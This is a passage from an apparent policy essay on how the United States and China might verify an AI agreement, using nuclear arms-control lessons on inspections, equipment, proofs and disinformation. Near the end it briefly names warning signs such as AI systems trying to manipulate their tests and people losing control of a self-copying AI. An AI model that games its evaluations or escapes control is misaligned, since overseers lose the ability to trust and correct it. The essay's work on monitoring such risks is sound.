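| Three of five | 0.1% | 68% |

If one alarm is enough for an accusation, a complying rival has nearly a one in four chance of being falsely accused at each inspection. A distrustful official who wanted to ignore four clean reports would often have an alarm to cite. Requiring two alarms removes most false accusations and still catches nine cheats in ten. The two governments would have to choose the rule before seeing any data, because afterwards each would know which rule gave the answer it wanted.

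### Equipment that both sides can accept

An inspector could measure the radiation from a sealed container to check that it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead is made. Both sides therefore need to trust the instrument, but the host may suspect that one brought by the inspector contains a hidden recorder, and the inspector may suspect that one supplied by the host is rigged to confirm a warhead every time.

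In 2007, Britain and Norway began building an *information barrier* together, an instrument that shows only whether a measurement passes or fails. It uses gamma rays to estimate the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and compares this with an agreed threshold. The team used cheap commercial parts and wrote the software in two ways to learn which would be easier for a suspicious party to check. In 2012 they tested the instrument on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present, and then improved its accuracy.

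Norway and the United Kingdom describe the instrument as a research tool that would be hard to use in the field. A pass also shows only that the container holds plutonium of the right grade, which need not be in a warhead. Similarly, a sensor in a data centre might correctly show that the chips connected to it had stayed within an agreed limit while forbidden work went on in another building.

Choosing instruments at random can help the inspector guard against tampering. The two sides might build ten identical copies of an instrument, from which the inspector picks one to use and five to take away and dismantle. If the host had secretly altered one copy, the inspector would have a one in ten chance of using it and an even chance of finding the alteration. But the inspector probably could not dismantle the copy that measured a warhead, because it may still contain secrets and the host is unlikely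 to let it leave.

Open Skies, a treaty that lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, is a working example of agreed equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors. The observed country may also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. But cameras are easier to examine than AI chips, and the paper warns that a partner in a joint project could hide a backdoor in what the two sides build.

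### How honest inspections go wrong

Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries, a nuclear state called Torland and a non-nuclear one called Luvania. In December 2010, British staff played the Torland hosts at a British weapons establishment, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help.

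Torland, the host, withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. Without these details, the inspectors could not tell whether seals on the containers would work, whether someone could remove material unnoticed, or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. The hosts' vague descriptions also led the inspectors to misunderstand what the building was for. The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into the dismantling process, and Torland's caution about secrets had looked much like an attempt to hide a violation.

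The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) compared the 2010 exercise with two more cooperative ones, held in 2008 and 2009, and concluded that a host who volunteers help could make inspection easier and raise confidence in the result. The comparison is rough, because Norway hosted the earlier exercises and the site was different. A cheating host can also be helpful, and Norway and Britain warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the evidence.

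*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes another rehearsal, in which the United States and Britain played two nuclear states negotiating over equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts how the two teams argued over who should confirm that the instruments were genuine. The monitoring team did not expect to explain its tests, but the host team wanted an equal part in them because a badly run test could make a complying country appear to be cheating. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling, and the monitors' refusals made the hosts doubt their sincerity.

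American and Chinese engineers would presumably find these questions harder to settle at the door of a data centre than close allies with nothing at stake did, so an agreement would need to state in advance who may test each device and who must explain the results. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) studied trust through simulated inspections with participants from six countries, including the United States and Russia. The researchers expect that protecting secrets will make complete confidence very difficult, and probably impossible.

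Engineers have begun similar work for AI. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo describes its pilot, which monitors the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of their computations. Amodo also reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This makes the results more believable than a developer's own tests, although the account comes from Amodo, which builds such equipment itself.

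The Institute for Progress proposes going further, with prizes, shared test sites and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does. An American government office and American companies would lead most of this work. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept the finished equipment without taking it apart, and they might also want a part in designing it.

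### Who should inspect

Even perfect equipment needs people to install it and to judge unclear results. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more than two parties, they inspected each other in 53 per cent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26 per cent, and an existing outside organisation did it in 21 per cent.

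Independent bodies handled only about a fifth of all 99 arrangements, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, in which one state questions whether another is complying. Chennery and colleagues infer that an inspectorate's credibility matters most when relations are hostile.

Another possible explanation is that the superpowers had their own satellites and could raise suspicions with each other directly, while most members of a large treaty had no such means. The figures also describe what treaties provide for, which may differ from what states do. For example, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, although the treaty allows them.

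*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The American–Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Wan and colleagues argue that the strongest systems arose when both sides had equal reason and ability to demand inspections, and that agreements among many states have weaker verification.

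The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme fits this explanation poorly. It scored 49, although it had several parties and almost all its inspections were in Iran. The scores also depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they measure how a system was designed, not whether anyone believed its reports. For example, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 54 but still ended in mutual accusations.

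If an AI agreement followed the historical pattern, the United States and China would each send inspectors to the other's data centres. Each government would need to trust only its own staff, but other countries would have little reason to accept either side's findings. A neutral inspectorate could persuade more of them if they trusted the people who ran it.

A joint inspectorate would fall somewhere between these models, and the value of its findings would depend heavily on its voting rules. If both governments had to approve every finding, the inspectorate could report a violation only with the violator's consent, so its failure to report one would be weak evidence of compliance. It could avoid this problem by publishing the readings along with any disagreement about them.

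Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. That sequence is practical, but at first it would do little to reassure a rival that thinks the government doing the overseeing is cheating.

### Proofs that few people can check

Cryptography might let a state prove that it has complied without showing how. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green one that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one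 in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

A developer might similarly prove that a training run followed an agreed program and stayed below 10²² operations, without revealing the model or its data. This would address the developer's fear of exposing secrets and the rival's suspicion that someone had altered the calculation. It would not show that the developer had declared every chip. Daley adds that such a proof limits what the rival learns only if its stated assumptions hold, and that no proof can settle how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should rule on unclear evidence.

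Very few ministers could check the mathematics of the proof, so most would have to rely on cryptographers. These could be their own government's cryptographers, using checking software they had written themselves, so an American official would not need to trust a Chinese expert about the proof. The hardware that recorded the training run would be a weaker point. Specialists could agree that the proof was valid but disagree about whether the records fed into it were real, and voters might hear only that the experts disagreed.

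No published study appears to have tested whether officials or the public find such proofs convincing. Researchers could give three groups the same clean report and tell one that it came from an inspector's visit, another from a sensor, and the third from a mathematical proof. If people believed the inspector most, governments might do better to have inspectors present the proof's results.

### Why more access can make agreement harder

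Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Each would know what the other was planning without having to stop its own training. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the chips' records with lists of chips and ask for access when something did not match.

Even this modest agreement could run into what Daley calls a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials whose approval the agreement needs can then cite this doubt to demand stronger verification. Stronger verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

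Advances in AI could help analysts work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking compliance data with satellite images, hiring records and power use. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data in ten years. Better monitoring may therefore make an agreement less likely, even though it catches more violations.

Daley proposes making the evidence of compliance separable from everything else the data might reveal, a property Daley calls *filterability*. Before a method was used, a technical body would specify what the method could disclose beyond the fact of compliance. It would then test what leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other sources. The rules would limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the inspected state would receive records that let it check what the inspectors had collected and kept.

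The amount of data gives a rough idea of how much a report could reveal. A yes-or-no answer once a month can convey at most 12 bits of information a year, while an hourly figure for how busy the chips are, given to the nearest per cent, could convey about 58,000. Even one bit can be valuable if it reveals something important, but a rival could reconstruct far more of a laboratory's work from the hourly figures than from the monthly answers.

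The British and Norwegian information barrier applies the same principle to a single measurement. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether the approach would work for a whole system facing a hostile state. The approach also could not limit what the rival learns through ordinary spying.

Daley also wants stricter tests of the doubts themselves. Anyone who claimed China could hide a large training run would have to show how, in a test whose assumptions both sides had accepted beforehand. The testers would disclose their funding and margins of error, and others would repeat the work. A panel that both governments trusted could handle the sensitive cases and publish only its conclusions. These steps might make it harder to revive an objection that had failed its test, though a politician could still reject the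 panel.

Daley's loop is an argument from history, and nobody has tested it on AI. Seismology developed differently, because better instruments outside a country's borders reduced the need to inspect sites inside them. The loop seems most likely where evidence has to come from inside the rival's buildings, which is true of most evidence about what AI chips are doing.

### Testing the methods before the negotiations

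In July 1976, before negotiations on a full nuclear test ban had begun, a disarmament committee in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for detecting tests. Dahlman (2013), a former chairman of the group, describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*. The group met for four weeks a year for two decades, and between meetings hundreds of people in many countries built and tested equipment.

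An international seismic monitoring network held its first large trial in 1984, when 75 stations in 37 countries sent data to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Most of the events the centres analysed were earthquakes, which was useful for building confidence because no government had a political reason to want a particular answer about an earthquake. Soviet and American analysts could find out how well the system worked before anyone used it to accuse either country.

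By the third trial, which began in 1995, 60 countries were taking part. The design the group proposed in 1978 became the basis of the monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Dahlman attributes the success partly to the group's official status, which encouraged governments to fund it, and partly to stable leadership, with only two chairmen in 20 years. Politics still limited the group to seismic methods.

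Agreement on methods did not produce agreement on the test-ban treaty. Specialists from India and Pakistan presented research, according to a document from the Group of Scientific Experts, but both countries refused to sign the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Their governments had reasons for testing that seismic monitoring could not address.

Brazil and Norway have proposed a group on this model to develop methods of verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. Daley thinks 20 years is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

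An AI group could test sensors on ordinary commercial work in a third country's data centre, much as earthquakes were used to test seismic monitoring. American and Chinese engineers would analyse the same readings separately, then compare their answers with what the chips had done. Both governments would then know the sensors' measured error rates, which would make it harder for either to change its opinion of the sensors after an unwelcome result.

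### Deciding in advance what counts as a violation

Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what would count as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. This would address the suspicion that the other side will redefine the rules to suit itself. It would also make disputes less likely, such as the one over the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, where some members of Congress argued that the Soviet Union had not yet broken the treaty.

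The consequences of a violation could begin with extra inspections and escalate to the states losing access to each other's markets. They would have to come quickly, because a state that has trained a forbidden model can then copy it. Daley therefore favours checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges. Clear definitions have a drawback, however, because a state that wants to cheat can use them to see exactly what it can do without breaking the rules.

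### Hawks who vouch for an agreement

An agreement also needs support at home, and who recommends it may matter as much as the evidence. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more willing to support reconciliation with a rival when a hawkish president pursued it than when a dovish one did. People had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, and were more likely to see a hawk who pursued it as a moderate.

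These experiments concerned peaceful overtures, so they do not show that a hawk's endorsement would make people believe a clean report. That seems plausible, though, because a hawk who says that China has complied is saying something unexpected. The hawk would have to be willing, in principle, to accept evidence of compliance. A government that depended on such endorsements would also give a few sceptics the power to block the agreement.

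Mattes and Weeks tested the saying that only Nixon could go to China, which refers to President Nixon's reputation as an anti-communist. That reputation helped him with Americans, but he also had to reassure Chinese leaders who expected hostility. French (2014), in *Motivated Reasoning in US-China Deterrence and Reassurance*, attributes part of Nixon's success to clear, consistent and frequent signals.

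Between 1969 and 1972 the Nixon administration eased limits on trade and travel with China, stopped regular naval patrols through the Taiwan Strait and rejected a Soviet proposal that the two superpowers coordinate against a possible Chinese nuclear provocation. It also sent scores of public and private messages. At first Chinese officials dismissed these moves as a new way to pursue an old, hostile policy. When Nixon extended the Vietnam War into Cambodia, Chinese sceptics used the expansion to discredit the earlier signals, and rapprochement stalled until the administration had rebuilt its record.

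French contrasts this with 1950, when President Truman promised not to carry the Korean War into China. Chinese leaders replied by quoting General Douglas MacArthur on dominating Asian ports from the air, and by pointing to American air attacks on villages near their border. French calls their response motivated reasoning, though it may also have been reasonable, because American-led forces were advancing towards the border.

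Chinese and Soviet troops had recently fought on their shared border, and China needed a partner against Moscow, which helped Nixon regardless of his signals. French acknowledges this but still thinks the signals mattered. One case cannot show how much they contributed, or whether they would have worked if China had felt secure.

Consistency would be difficult over AI. An Institute for Progress report recommends both preparing verification measures with China and tightening chip controls to extend the American lead. A sceptic in Beijing could quote the recommendation on chip controls as the real purpose of the verification measures, much as Chinese leaders once quoted MacArthur. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues for keeping safety talks apart from the economic contest. That would be hard because inspectors would be counting the same chips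 that Washington refuses to sell.

### Disinformation about the results

Even good evidence can lose its effect if people see it alongside many false claims. Gamberini's *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* describes how Russia spread many alternative explanations that contradicted each other after its agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Britain. Russia also tried to discredit the international chemical weapons inspectorate's work on attacks in Syria and attempted a cyberattack on the inspectorate's headquarters.

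Flooding people with conflicting stories succeeds if they conclude that nobody can know what happened, even if they don't believe any particular lie. Each of them can then fall back on their existing view of the rival. The conflicting stories also give anyone who already distrusts the inspectorate reasons to reject an unwelcome result.

Gamberini expects similar trouble at every stage of a treaty. A government might misrepresent the other side's position during talks, and a third country that disliked the treaty might try to turn American opinion against it. Senate approval takes a two-thirds majority, so a small shift in opinion could be enough to block the treaty. Once the treaty took effect, a party could circulate forged documents or false data to undermine the official exchange. Gamberini worries mainly about Russia and China, but Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too. In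 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had run a secret campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

AI monitoring data would be easy to fake, because few people could tell a forged log from a real one. Digital signatures would let specialists prove which records came from the agreed sensors, but not that the sensors had been monitoring the right chips, and few members of the public would check a signature. An inspectorate might protect itself better against forgeries by publishing results on a fixed schedule, so that people knew when to expect a real report and where to find it.

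### Agreement without trust, and the problem of a decisive lead

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a first agreement should assume permanent distrust. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the United States and China need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, such as losing control of an AI system that can copy itself. They would choose warning signs in advance and slow or pause specified work if those signs appeared. Verification could be imperfect as long as cheating was easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each side did better by complying.

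In Gan's model, even a fairly weak monitor can deter a rival that has something to lose, which supports the last point. The warning signs are a harder problem. Wagman suggests watching for unusual growth in chip use, which outsiders could partly observe. Other suggested signs, such as AI doing more of the research on its own successors or trying to manipulate its tests, would show up mainly in companies' internal records. Checking for them would require the kind of access that starts Daley's loop.

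Gamberini identifies a limit to cooperation without trust. Rivals who suspect each other's motives can still write detailed treaties, but not if one of them is committed to denying whatever the evidence shows. Wagman's pact could therefore work even if officials expected cheating, but it would fail if no result could reassure them.

All these remedies assume that both governments would want an agreement if they could verify it. Daley accepts that they may not. If a country believes that a large enough lead in AI would give it a lasting and decisive advantage, giving its rival advance warning would only reduce that advantage. The leading country would therefore have little reason to take part in monitoring, though the country behind might welcome it.

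Suppose a leader values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100 and a fully verified agreement at 10. If the leader sees a 70 per cent chance of winning, the expected value of racing is 40 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), so the leader will refuse the agreement even if cheating is impossible. The leader would accept only if they put their chance of winning below 55 per cent. Better sensors would not change that decision, because the leader is not worried about cheating.

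Fear of the technology could change the leader's preference. Suppose the leader also believes that racing might end in an accident in which it would lose 400, whoever was ahead. It would then prefer the agreement if it put the chance of an accident above about 7 per cent. Wagman has this kind of shared interest in mind. It depends on evidence about how dangerous AI is, which no inspection of the rival would supply.

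Before the September summit, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the AP that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two leaders could instead start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.
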